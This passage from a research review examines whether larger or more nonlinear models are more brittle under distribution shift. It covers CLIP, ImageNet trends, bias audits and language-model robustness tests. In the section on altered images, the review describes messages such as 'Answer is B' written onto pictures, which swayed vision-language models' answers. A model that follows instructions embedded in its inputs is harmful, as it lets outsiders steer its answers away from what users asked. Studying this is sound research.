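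Nonlinear models can also be trained to handle distribution shift. Helli and colleagues trained a version of TabPFN on artificial tables in which the causal relations between variables shifted gradually over time. A second artificial process controlled the shifts, so the model could learn typical patterns of drift and extrapolate them. They tested it on 8 artificial and 10 real datasets, using data from later periods than the training data. Its accuracy was 0.744, compared with 0.688 for the strongest baseline, its AUC was 0.832, compared with 0.786, and it was better calibrated. The model was still a highly nonlinear transformer, though it could also use the date of each row.

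## Large image models and the case that scale improves robustness

The evidence from photographs is mostly against the claim that highly nonlinear models are more brittle under distribution shift. Image classifiers that are more accurate on familiar data are usually more accurate on unfamiliar data too, and logistic regression follows the same trend as deep networks. Some very large models do better than this trend predicts, but their training data explain more of the advantage than their size does. In one audit, the larger models became more likely to label Black men as criminals as their training data grew.

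### One trend for simple and deep models

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and compared each one's accuracy on new data from the original source with its accuracy on shifted data. Much of the work used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They rescaled both accuracies with the probit function and fitted a straight line for each shift.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | Variation the line explains |
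|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A new test set collected in almost the same way | 1,060 | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | The same classes from another collection | 949 | 99.1% |
| ImageNet | A new test set collected in almost the same way | 219 | 99.6% |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 98.4% |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 66 | 88.1% |
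| Wildlife cameras, models without pretraining | Cameras in new places | 63 | 53.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the models included logistic regression, random forests, kernel machines and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the labels of the most similar training images. All of them lay on the same line as the deep networks, so the comparison shows no loss of effective robustness from nonlinearity.

Miller and colleagues also trained models on as little as 1% of the data and tested networks after every pass through the training set. Less data or less training lowered a network's accuracy on both test sets and moved it down the same line. This helps in comparing networks with logistic regression, which is far less accurate than a good network on these photographs, because the two kinds of model might otherwise occupy separate stretches of the line.

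### How a straight line can arise

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of the trend. Suppose the inputs for two classes follow bell curves with spread σ in a space of d dimensions, centred on μ and −μ. A linear classifier with weights θ is right with probability

Φ( θ·μ / (|θ|σ) ),

where Φ(z) is again the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Now suppose a shift multiplies σ by γ and replaces μ with αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction. The accuracy becomes

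Φ( (α/γ) × θ·μ / (|θ|σ) + (β/γσ) × θ·Δ / |θ| ).

In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one. With 100,000 dimensions, θ·Δ / |θ| is typically about 0.003, so the second term nearly vanishes. This leaves a straight line on the probit scale, with slope α/γ, that is the same for every linear classifier. The proof does not cover nonlinear models, but nearest-neighbour classifiers followed the same line in simulations.

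On a line like this, the shift gap depends only on accuracy. With a slope of 0.7, which Miller and colleagues used in their simulation, three models on the line would compare as follows.

| Accuracy before the shift | Accuracy after | Shift gap | Growth in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 64.3% | 5.7 points | 1.2 times |
| 90% | 81.5% | 8.5 points | 1.8 times |
| 99% | 94.8% | 4.2 points | 5.2 times |

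All three models have an effective robustness of zero. Comparing the first two by their shift gaps would make the better model look more brittle, while comparing the last two would make it look less brittle.

### Why better models keep their lead

*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) gives an explanation that applies to any kind of classifier. Its premise is that a more accurate model gets right nearly everything that a less accurate one does. Mania and Sra checked this on every pair of 66 ImageNet models. In each pair, the less accurate model was right and the more accurate one wrong on fewer than 9% of images. In 76% of pairs, the figure was below 5%. If two models with accuracies of 70% and 80% made mistakes independently, it would be 0.7 × 0.2, or 14%.

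Suppose three models classify 60%, 70% and 80% of images correctly, and each gets right every image that the weaker ones do. The second model then gets an extra 10% of the images right, and the third another 10%. If the shift changes each of these two sets' share of the images by at most 20% of its original value, each share ends up between 8% and 12%. The second model must then lie within 2 percentage points of the line through the other two, whatever happens to the images that all three get right.

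The guarantee no longer holds under a larger shift. Mania and Sra give an example in which the two sets become 40% and 0%, so the accuracies are 50%, 90% and 90%, and the second model is 20 points above the line. Between ImageNet and its new test set, the frequencies of such sets changed by no more than about 38%, apart from a small allowance. That limits the deviation to 5.5 points for perfectly ordered models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. If the models made mistakes independently, the same amount of shift could produce a deviation of 16.3 points.

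The argument for brittleness implies that the images only a flexible model classifies correctly are the ones it is most likely to misclassify after a shift. The CIFAR-10 results don't fit this, since the deep networks stayed on the same line as the simpler models.

### Shifts that break the trend

The clearest natural exception is Camelyon17, a set of images of breast-cancer tissue. The task is to detect tumours in slides from a hospital that did not supply training data, and hospitals stain and scan their slides differently. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% in-distribution accuracy had out-of-distribution accuracies ranging from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The variation remained when they averaged ten training runs of each model. Accuracy at the original hospitals was therefore a poor guide to accuracy at a new one, though this does not show that the more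 nonlinear models did worse.

Random noise is another exception. When Miller and colleagues added independent noise to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 test images, a line explained only 44% of the variation between models. When the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the photographs, the figure rose to 93%. This fits their theory, in which the line holds only if the spread of the data changes by the same factor in every direction. Otherwise, even linear models can differ in robustness. For example, adding a ridge penalty can raise a linear model above the line.

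Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022), in *Models Out Of Line*, found a case where the trend reversed. They pruned three kinds of image network by different amounts and tested them on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The usual trend held well for changes in brightness but broke down for noise and pixelation. With one family of pruning methods, the networks that were more accurate on clean images tended to be less accurate on noisy ones. The average slope was −1.16, although the lines explained only 47% of the variation. The researchers also tested several other properties of the networks, such as how sharply their outputs respond to small changes in the input, and none consistently predicted robustness better than the rest.

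A shortcut can also reverse the trend, because the shift then acts on the feature a model uses rather than in a random direction. Suppose a core feature is right 80% of the time everywhere, while a shortcut is right 90% of the time in training and 10% after the shift. A model that uses only the core feature scores 80% before and after the shift, while one that uses only the shortcut falls from 90% to 10%, and both models could be linear.

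Wrong labels can favour the simpler model. Suppose annotators mislabel 10% of images in a consistent way. A flexible model that learns their habits scores 100% on new images labelled by the same annotators but 90% on correctly labelled ones. A simpler model that learns only the true rule scores 90% on the first set and 100% on the second. Here the flexible model has learned a detail specific to its source, as the argument for brittleness predicts. The regular trends on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet suggest that such cases had little influence there, but this may not hold for a dataset with worse labels.

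### How CLIP rose above the line

For years, hardly any model was clearly above the ImageNet line. That changed with CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their captions. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and training moves the representations of an image and its caption closer together. Like the models in Sarridis and colleagues' survey, CLIP classifies a photograph by finding the closest description, without being trained on that task. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on the new ImageNet test set. CLIP models lose about 6, while people do equally well on the original and new sets.

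Part of the reason may be that CLIP never trained on ImageNet's own training set. A model that does can learn patterns that help only on the original test. Miller and colleagues tested this idea by using ImageNet networks to classify CIFAR-10 images without further training. The networks' results fell on a different line from the usual CIFAR-10 one, closer to equal accuracy on both test sets. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the results returned to the usual line.

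CLIP-type models also improve with scale. Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, trained a range of them on LAION, a public collection of captioned images from the web. They called the models OpenCLIP and varied the size of the network, the size of the dataset and the number of examples each model saw. They then fitted the error rate E to the total amount of computation C with

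E = β × C^α.

Ten times as much computation multiplied the error by 10^α, where α was −0.11 on ImageNet and −0.13 on a group of harder variants that includes sketches and artworks.

| Models | Test | Exponent | Reduction in error with ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | ImageNet | −0.11 | 22% |
| OpenCLIP | Robustness sets | −0.13 | 26% |
| OpenAI's CLIP | ImageNet | −0.16 | 31% |
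| OpenAI's CLIP | Robustness sets | −0.24 | 42% |

If an OpenCLIP model had error rates of 30% on ImageNet and 40% on the robustness sets, ten times the computation would reduce them to about 23.3% and 29.7%. The shift gap would shrink from 10 points to 6.4, whereas the claim implies that it should widen for larger models. But the two OpenCLIP exponents are close, so the ratio of robustness-set error to ImageNet error falls by only about 4%, and most of the improvement under distribution shift accompanies the improvement on ImageNet.

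These exponents do not isolate the effect of model size. Cherti and colleagues fitted each curve to the best models at each level of computation, and those models differed in size, data and length of training. Small models gained nothing from a dataset five times as large, and sometimes got worse, unless they also trained for longer. A larger model barely improved with longer training until it also had more data.

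OpenAI's models had steeper exponents than OpenCLIP models with the same architectures and similar training procedures. Cherti and colleagues suspect the training data caused the difference, since changing the number of examples per training step had little effect in their tests.

### Training data as the main cause

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested five possible reasons for CLIP's position above the line: the size of its training set, the kinds of image in it, the use of captions in training, the use of descriptions to classify images, and the loss function that compares images with captions.

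They could rule out dataset size because earlier work had shown that randomly removing training images lowers accuracy but leaves a model on the same line. In its own tests, OpenAI had found that neither the network's architecture nor its size affected CLIP's effective robustness.

To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They trained one network on the images with this text and another on the same images with class labels. Both networks fell on roughly the same line, well below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting training with the text network from OpenAI's CLIP raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

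Fang and colleagues then tried the reverse, keeping a varied set of images and removing most of the language. They used 15 million Flickr photographs from outside ImageNet. One model learned from the images alone and then from class labels, which they assigned to about 11% of the photographs by searching the captions for class names. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted tests. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%. The two models had similar effective robustness, and both were above the line for models trained on ImageNet.

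The wording of the descriptions did not explain the advantage either. In more than a hundred experiments, some wordings raised effective robustness, but only by as much as mixing in random guesses would have. Random guesses shrink the gap by lowering accuracy. Networks trained on ImageNet with several losses of the same general type as CLIP's stayed close to the usual line.

These experiments make the training distribution the best explanation for CLIP's robustness, but they do not identify which property of the images matters. Fang and colleagues think it is diversity. They could not retrain OpenAI's model on other data, and their own models were only about half as accurate as OpenAI's. Overlap between CLIP's training images and the test sets may also contribute to its advantage. CLIP shows that a very large nonlinear model can be robust, but it does not show that size or nonlinearity caused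 the robustness.

### Perturbed images and model size

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 image models on altered pictures. The alterations included random changes in colour, geometric patterns laid over the image, added objects, blur and noise, and artistic versions of the same objects. These tests are closer to distribution shift than to the attacks that Goodfellow and colleagues studied. The failure rate was the share of images a model classified correctly at first but got wrong after the change. The best fit was

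failure rate = 141.18 − 13.39 × log₁₀(number of parameters).

This gives a failure rate of 34.1% for a model with 100 million parameters and 20.7% for one with a billion. Ten times as much training data was associated with a drop of only 3.2 points.

The models with more parameters usually had more training data too (correlation 0.59). When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a drop of 12.5 points, and a tenfold increase in data with a drop of 0.5. This separates model size from the amount of data, but not from data quality, architecture or training method, which also varied.

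Some models were far from the trend. DINOv2-G, which has 1.14 billion parameters and was trained on 142 million carefully selected images, had a failure rate of 10.3%, about half of what the formula predicts. SwinV2-L, with 198 million parameters, had a failure rate of 16.8% instead of the predicted 30%, a difference as large as the improvement the formula predicts from a tenfold increase in size.

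Comparisons within a model family are more informative about the effect of size. The four DINOv2 models share the same training images and range from 23 million to 1.14 billion parameters. The larger ones were more robust, which is evidence that extra capacity can help under perturbation. The study did not compare them with models of equal accuracy, so it does not show that they had higher effective robustness.

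Training on images with overlaid patterns could make a small model more robust too. An ordinary ResNet-50 did badly even when the patterns were faint. After fine-tuning on patterned images, it came close to human performance, but the improvement did not carry over to patterns in new colours. Six people who took the test stayed above 93% accuracy even with the strongest pattern, while the best models were about 87% accurate on those images.

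### Animals in unusual places

Most robustness tests for ImageNet models contain images that are difficult for those models. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) argued that such tests may overstate the robustness of CLIP, which was trained on different data and could have different weaknesses. The researchers built a test called CounterAnimal from about 13,000 wildlife photographs of 45 kinds of animal, with each animal shown in both a common and a less common setting. One CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass.

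Every CLIP model tested was less accurate in the unusual settings. The table gives results for models of increasing size, all trained on the version of LAION with about two billion images.

| Model | Common setting | Unusual setting | Drop | Growth in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 points | 1.7 times |
| ViT-L/14 | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 points | 1.9 times |
| ViT-H/14 | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 points | 1.9 times |
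| ViT-G/14 | 86.8% | 73.3% | 13.5 points | 2.0 times |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 points | 1.9 times |

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger CLIP models are more robust. The drop in accuracy under distribution shift shrinks by almost half from the smallest model to the largest. But the shift increases the error rate by about the same factor at every size, so much of the smaller drop reflects the larger models' higher accuracy in general.

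Better data helped at least as much as a bigger model. ViT-L/14 dropped only 9.4 points when trained on DataComp, a more carefully filtered collection, and was more accurate in both settings than the much larger ViT-bigG/14 in the table. Simply adding more web data did not reliably reduce the drop. In their survey, Sarridis and colleagues also found a large benefit from curated data and none on average from size alone.

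Wang and colleagues also report that the unusual settings affected ordinary ImageNet models less than CLIP models. This is partly because they chose the photographs using one particular CLIP model. They kept only animals for which its accuracy differed by more than 5 percentage points between settings, and used the settings where it did best and worst. The result shows that neither kind of model is more robust in general, since each looks worse on tests built around its own mistakes.

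Two studies from 2025 dispute how much of the drop the backgrounds cause. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, cut the animals out, placed them on plain grey and enlarged them to fill the frame. This reduced a CLIP model's gap between the two settings from 15.0 to 8.5 points. The gap should have disappeared if the background were its only cause. A different method, which directs a model's attention to the animal without removing the background, only reduced the gap from 17.0 to 15.2 points.

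Rubinstein and colleagues infer that the photographs in unusual settings are harder for other reasons too. The first method is the better test because it actually removes the background, and it closes a little over two fifths of the gap. Even that figure may overstate the role of backgrounds, since enlarging an animal can make it easier to recognise. On Waterbirds, by contrast, the same treatment raised the worst-group accuracy of a large CLIP model from 83.6% to 96.0%, and that of a smaller one from 72.9% to 92.5%. The background clearly caused most of the errors there, and the smaller model depended on it more.

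To find which parts of a photograph led to each error, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, hid one region at a time from a CLIP model and measured how much its score for the predicted label fell. The model misclassified 32.1% of the photographs in common settings and 46.6% of those in unusual ones. Background regions accounted for only 6.2% of the errors in the first group and 7.3% in the second. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

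This method probably undercounts the influence of backgrounds. If a model needs snow to tell a polar bear from a brown bear, it may misclassify a polar bear on grass even when it focuses only on the bear. Agarwal and colleagues would attribute that error to the animal, although the missing snow caused it. Their controlled test suggests a larger effect. They used an image editor to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 kinds of background, and the model's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points. Accuracy hardly changed for some classes but fell by more than 50 points for others. Flaws in the edited images could account for part of the drop.

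Adding a linear classifier to a large model can make it rely more on shortcuts. *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) compared CLIP's usual method of matching images to descriptions with linear classifiers trained on CLIP's internal features. The linear classifiers were more vulnerable to spurious correlations in their training data. In a test on skin lesions, one of them relied on background features, and correcting this made it more robust.

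### Racial bias as datasets grow

Higher accuracy under distribution shift does not mean a model treats people more fairly. In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) audited 14 OpenCLIP models trained on either 400 million or about two billion LAION images. They showed the models portraits of 597 people who had described their own race and gender. All wore the same grey T-shirt and had neutral expressions. The models had to choose between "human being" and seven offensive labels, including "criminal", "thief" and "gorilla".

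With the larger dataset, the models became less likely to label people as apes but more likely to label them as criminals, though the second effect depended on model size. The probability of "criminal" rose by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men in the larger ViT-L models, but fell by 20% and 47%, respectively, in the smaller ViT-B models.

The way the models turn scores into probabilities exaggerates small differences. If c is the similarity between an image and a label's description, then

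probability of a label = exp(100c) / sum of exp(100c) over all eight labels.

Raising one label's similarity by 0.01 multiplies its odds by about 2.7. If "criminal" started at 20%, a rise of about 0.007 in its similarity would increase its probability by 65%, to 33%. A large percentage change in probability therefore need not mean a large change inside the model, though the harm is real if someone uses the model to label people.

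*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), an earlier audit with the same portraits, shows that bias can worsen while accuracy improves. Moving to the larger dataset raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.5%, but the average probability of "criminal" for Black men rose from 0.22 to 0.65. The larger dataset also doubled a measure of gender skew in OpenCLIP models, according to the related work section of *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025).

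These results do not directly show bias amplification, because the audits did not measure how strongly the training data link each group with crime. The larger dataset also appears to contain proportionally more hateful material, so a model could become more biased just by learning the data accurately. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) report a similar pattern for snap judgements about faces, with CLIP models trained on more data reproducing subtler human biases.

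However, dataset contents cannot fully explain the results of Birhane and colleagues, since the smaller and larger models trained on the same two datasets and changed in opposite directions. Greater capacity may have let the larger models learn associations that the smaller ones missed. But all the ViT-L models in the audit shared one architecture, so the evidence that size matters is weak.

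## Language models of different sizes under changed inputs and on tests of social bias

Developers often release a language model in several sizes, from under a billion parameters to more than 70 billion. The models in such a family differ mainly in size. None of the comparisons described here includes a linear model, so they provide no direct evidence about nonlinearity.

Larger models were more robust than smaller ones when the same text was split into unusual pieces, or when researchers blocked the words the models were most likely to produce. They were often no more robust, and sometimes less, when a tool failed or when researchers altered an image. In tests of social bias, larger models tended to favor one of two groups more strongly, but mainly when they had to choose between them.

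### The same text in unusual pieces

Before a language model processes a text, software called a tokeniser splits it into chunks called tokens, always in the same way. For example, it might keep "time" as one token rather than split it into "ti" and "me". Splitting the text in an unusual way doesn't change the text or the right answer, but it gives the model an input unlike those it trained on.

Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested models on randomly chosen divisions of text in 27 languages. They compared three sizes of Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and reported the relative drop:

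relative drop = (normal score − score with unusual tokens) / normal score.

The last column below converts this into points. It is approximate because the scores are averages over several languages.

| Task | Parameters | Normal score | Relative drop | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems | 4 billion | 44.3 | 21.1% | 9.3 |
| Maths word problems | 8 billion | 45.9 | 19.9% | 9.2 |
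| Maths word problems | 14 billion | 45.3 | 16.2% | 7.3 |
| Questions about a passage | 4 billion | 47.6 | 14.6% | 7.0 |
| Questions about a passage | 8 billion | 58.1 | 12.0% | 7.0 |
| Questions about a passage | 14 billion | 65.3 | 10.8% | 7.1 |

On questions about a passage, all three sizes lost about 7 points, so the larger models look more robust only because that loss is a smaller fraction of their higher normal scores. The maths problems are better evidence that size helps, since the larger models had nearly the same normal score but lost about 2 points less. Results on two multiple-choice tests were similar. Going from 8 to 14 billion parameters reduced the relative drop from 8.5% to 7.2% on one and from 9.0% to 7.5% on the other, with no real gain in normal accuracy. The 4-billion model often failed to follow the instructions in these two tests, so its results there are unreliable.

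Model family mattered more than size. Averaged over six tasks, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters lost 23.8% of its score, while Qwen3 of the same size lost 11.4%. Averages also hide differences between groups of users. Qwen3's accuracy on science questions stayed fairly stable in English, French and Russian, even when the text was split into very small pieces, but fell further in Basque and Hungarian.

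### Forced changes of wording

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding-Level Taboo*, used this to make models continue from text they would not normally write. Whenever a model's most probable next token would have started a new word, they blocked it, so the model had to continue from the second most probable token. Their main measure was retention, the share of problems a model had solved normally that it still solved under blocking.

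Larger Qwen2.5 models generally recovered better on school maths problems, but not with every increase in size. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, retained 6% of their correct answers at 0.5 billion parameters, 23% at 3 billion, 8% at 7 billion, 59% at 32 billion and 39% at 72 billion. Instruction-tuned models, which are also trained to answer requests, retained 6% at the smallest size, 48% at 7 billion, 93% at 32 billion and 85% at 72 billion. The drop from 93% to 85% could be chance, because the largest models were tested on only 100 problems.

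The improvement in retention with size is unlikely to be a side effect of larger models' higher normal accuracy. A larger model solves more problems to begin with, including harder ones, and all of them count towards its retention, which should make a high percentage more difficult to achieve. The smallest models' percentages are less certain because they are based on fewer solved problems.

Instruction tuning had as large an effect as model size. When Kamijo and colleagues blocked the top eight choices instead of one, the instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter model retained 74% of its answers, while the base model of the same size retained only 13%. In the Llama family, instruction tuning made almost no difference at 8 billion parameters (16% against 14%). At 70 billion, the tuned model kept 75% of its normal accuracy and the base model kept 36%.

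Larger models did better than smaller ones only on tasks where a different wording was also acceptable. Models of every size failed almost completely at writing Python code, because a keyword such as "return" has no synonym. Multiple-choice accuracy also collapsed at every size, because the method blocked the letter the model would otherwise have given.

### Agents with unreliable tools

A tool-using agent is a language model that can call other software, for example to search a database. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) altered 199 tasks for such agents in 22 ways, most modelled on bugs that developers had reported. Some changes added typing errors or rephrased the request, and others added a second tool that resembled the right one. "Reward" changes gave misleading information about the tools, such as a name suggesting that the wrong tool was fast or cheap. "Transition"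 changes made the first tool call fail, for example with a timeout, and the model earned credit only if it then made the correct call.

The next table covers three language model families at sizes from 8 to 32 billion parameters. Each drop is a model's normal accuracy minus its average accuracy under that kind of input change.

| Model | Normal accuracy | Drop, misleading information | Accuracy left | Drop, failed call | Accuracy left |
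|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUA-RL 8B | 67.8% | 40.1 | 27.7% | 22.9 | 44.9% |
| MUA-RL 14B | 62.8% | 33.4 | 29.4% | 20.2 | 42.6% |
| MUA-RL 32B | 68.3% | 39.7 | 28.6% | 21.8 | 46.5% |
| LoopTool 8B | 71.4% | 42.9 | 28.5% | 29.6 | 41.8% |
| LoopTool 32B | 77.9% | 50.9 | 27.0% | 39.6 | 38.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 67.3% | 40.9 | 26.4% | 29.3 | 38.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74.9% | 46.4 | 28.5% | 25.0 | 49.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 75.4% | 36.6 | 38.8% | 37.7 | 37.7% |

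A larger drop can simply reflect higher accuracy on normal tasks, but LoopTool's larger version lost its entire 6.5-point lead on those tasks when tools gave misleading information or failed. Qwen3 kept a clear lead at 32 billion parameters under misleading information but not after failed calls, and MUA-RL hardly changed. The margin of error on each drop is about 7 points, so the smaller differences could be chance.

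Larger models handled confusingly similar tools better. From the smallest to the largest model, the drop in accuracy from these tools shrank from 15.6 points to slightly below zero in MUA-RL, from 17.3 to 12.0 in LoopTool and from 17.1 to 10.4 in Qwen3. Typing errors and rephrasing lowered every model's accuracy by less than 5 points. Averaged over all the altered tasks, the 32-billion-parameter models were 3 to 8 points more accurate than the 8-billion-parameter models in their families, but their vulnerability to misleading information and failed calls mostly remained.

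Training on altered tasks did more than extra size to reduce those weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on tasks with altered requests, extra tools and misleading information. Misleading information then lowered its accuracy by 33.1 points, compared with 45.0 points for the same model trained on ordinary tasks. Failed calls, which the training had not included, lowered accuracy by 23.1 points, compared with 31.5. Both versions were about 64% accurate under normal conditions. Increasing model size from 8 to 32 billion parameters did not reduce either drop by as much in any of the three families.

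### Altered images

In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. They made small changes to the pictures, such as moving the image sideways by up to 16 pixels or rotating it by 30 degrees. They also wrote short messages on the pictures, such as "Answer is B". They counted how often a model's answer changed. The table shows results on SEEDBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images.

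| Model | Normal accuracy | Answers changed by a written message | Images with an answer changed by at least one alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 61.7% | 19.2% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 65.4% | 27.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 65.7% | 19.6% | 39.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | 33.0% | 7.6% | 19.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 55.9% | 8.7% | 25.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 47.0% | 20.3% | 47.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 53.0% | 31.6% | 67.1% |

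No family became more stable as it grew, although the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model was about as stable as the 2-billion one. The differences between sizes were larger on MMMU, a harder test covering many academic subjects. Written messages changed 25% of the 2-billion Qwen model's answers on that test, 49% of the 4-billion model's, and 39% at both 8 and 32 billion. The 32-billion model is hard to compare with the others because the scoring method gave it unusually low accuracy even on unaltered images.

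A model can change few of its answers, or have a small shift gap, and still perform poorly under distribution shift. LLaVA-OneVision with 0.5 billion parameters had the most stable answers in the table, but its accuracy was only 8 points above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

A changed answer could also be an improvement, because each message named an option that the model had not chosen, and that option was sometimes the right one. In one set of tests on the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, 685 right answers became wrong and 881 wrong answers became right, so the messages raised its accuracy. Random letters changed 6.4% of its answers and an empty box changed 4.3%, which suggests that the model was partly following the text. A larger model may change its answer more often because it reads and follows written instructions better.

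Reading cannot be the whole explanation, because the larger Gemma model changed its answers more often even under alterations that contain no text. Between 4 and 12 billion parameters, the share of answers that changed rose from 9.7% to 14.5% for moving the image, from 17.3% to 25.9% for rotating it, and from 8.4% to 14.8% for an empty box. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that a larger model can be less stable than a smaller one with the same design.

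However, a model can change many of its answers without becoming less accurate. When Wani and colleagues moved images sideways, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model lost 616 right answers and gained 647, so its accuracy rose slightly.

### Preferences between groups

Early findings conflicted on whether larger language models are more biased. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, cite studies from 2022 and 2023 in which larger models had stronger stereotypical associations. They also cite 2023 work by Ganguli and colleagues suggesting that larger models show less bias, particularly after extensive further training to follow human values. Such training can teach a model to avoid openly prejudiced answers without removing the underlying associations.

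Marcuzzi and colleagues thought that the form of the question might explain some of the disagreement. In one form, the model judges each person or statement separately: "Should the school hire Mary?" and then the same question about James. In the other, it has to choose between them. Neither version gives enough information to justify a preference. The score for both forms is

preference = share favouring group 1 − share favouring group 2,

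where 0 means equal treatment and 1 or −1 means that the model always favours the same group.

Models usually showed much stronger preferences when they had to choose between people. In a test of decisions that benefit the person selected, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scored 0.77 in favour of women, meaning it chose the woman about 89% of the time. Its score was close to zero when it judged men and women separately.

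To study size, the researchers compared 12 models, a smaller and a larger one from each of six families. They used five tests each for gender, race and religion, which gave 15 correlations between the number of parameters and the strength of preference. When models had to choose, nine of the 15 correlations were statistically significant, ranging from 0.59 to 0.84. When models judged each case separately, only one was significant.

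The pattern was weaker across all 19 models in the study, some of which use only part of their network for each token. When size was measured by total parameters, five of the 15 correlations for forced choices were significant. Only two of the original 12 models have 70 billion parameters, and both are based on Llama. These two had the strongest gender preferences among the ten models in the main analysis in the test about beneficial decisions, so the Llama family may account for much of the correlation in that test.

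The correlations in this study are based on how far a model is from treating both groups equally, regardless of which group it favours, so a stronger preference is not always a stronger stereotype. On three of the five tests, models tended to favour stereotypical answers about gender. In the test about beneficial decisions, they favoured women, and when asked who had probably written a toxic sentence, they usually chose the man.

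A forced choice can also turn a slight leaning into a complete preference. Suppose a model recommends hiring Mary 90% of the time and James 80% of the time. The score for separate judgements divides each figure by their sum and takes the difference, which gives a preference of (0.9 − 0.8)/1.7, or about 0.06. If the same model always chooses Mary in a direct comparison, its preference is 1. A larger model could therefore score higher because it applies a weak association more consistently, even if the association is no stronger.

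A model can also score low because it performs the task poorly. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would have a preference of zero. Some of the growth with size could come from larger models choosing based on the content of the options instead of their order.

Reasoning step by step made preferences stronger. Without it, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's score on the test about beneficial decisions fell from 0.77 to 0.24. Marcuzzi and colleagues suggest that larger models have stronger preferences because they reason longer or better and have more capacity to memorise stereotypes. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

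Preferences nearly disappeared when the question contained enough information to answer it. In BBQ, a test of stereotypes in question answering, the gender preference then never exceeded 0.05. When the information was missing and models could say "Prefer not to answer", they did so in at least 80% of BBQ comparisons. But no model chose that option more than 20% of the time in a test that asked which of two statements was more unusual.

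The newest open models in the study could suppress some preferences when told to answer randomly. Qwen3.6 with 35 billion parameters then stayed within about 0.05 of equal treatment on four of the five gender tests, but still favoured one answer in the test about toxic sentences. With the same instruction, the older 70-billion-parameter Llama model had preferences from 0.28 to 0.92. The study left out the leading closed models because testing them would have cost too much. Their developers generally do not publish parameter counts, which would also make it hard to compare them by size.

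### Bias from the data and bias added by the model

If a model links a group to a label only as strongly as its training data do, it has inherited a bias rather than amplified it. Telling the two apart requires knowing how strong the link is in the data.

The study by Marcuzzi and colleagues uses equal treatment as the baseline and does not measure associations in the training text, so it cannot show whether larger models learned those associations more accurately or exaggerated them. In the controlled image experiments, researchers could tell the difference because they had set or counted the bias in the training data.

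Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, fine-tuned language models on a mixture of real text and text the models had written themselves. They varied the share of generated text from 0% to 50%. For the gender tests, the real data were short biographies, half of men and half of women, and the model learned to name each person's profession.

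Adding generated biographies made Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters more accurate on men's professions and less accurate on women's. The model also recommended higher salaries for both sexes, but the increase was usually larger for men. The comparison with 0% generated text shows that the generated data caused these changes.

Without instructions about gender, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men for every profession tested except architect, so the number of men and women in the generated text does not explain these results. The model could still have picked up a bias from how the biographies described men and women, which the counts do not measure.

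Repeating the process widened the gap in recommended salaries, which rose for men and fell for women. In each round, half the training data were real and balanced, and the other half were new biographies from the model. If a model only reproduced the average bias of its training data, a 20-point bias in its own text would shrink to 10 points after one round and 5 after two. The widening gap therefore suggests that training added to the bias. This evidence of amplification is indirect, however, because the model already had biases from its earlier training, and recommending salaries is a different task from naming professions.

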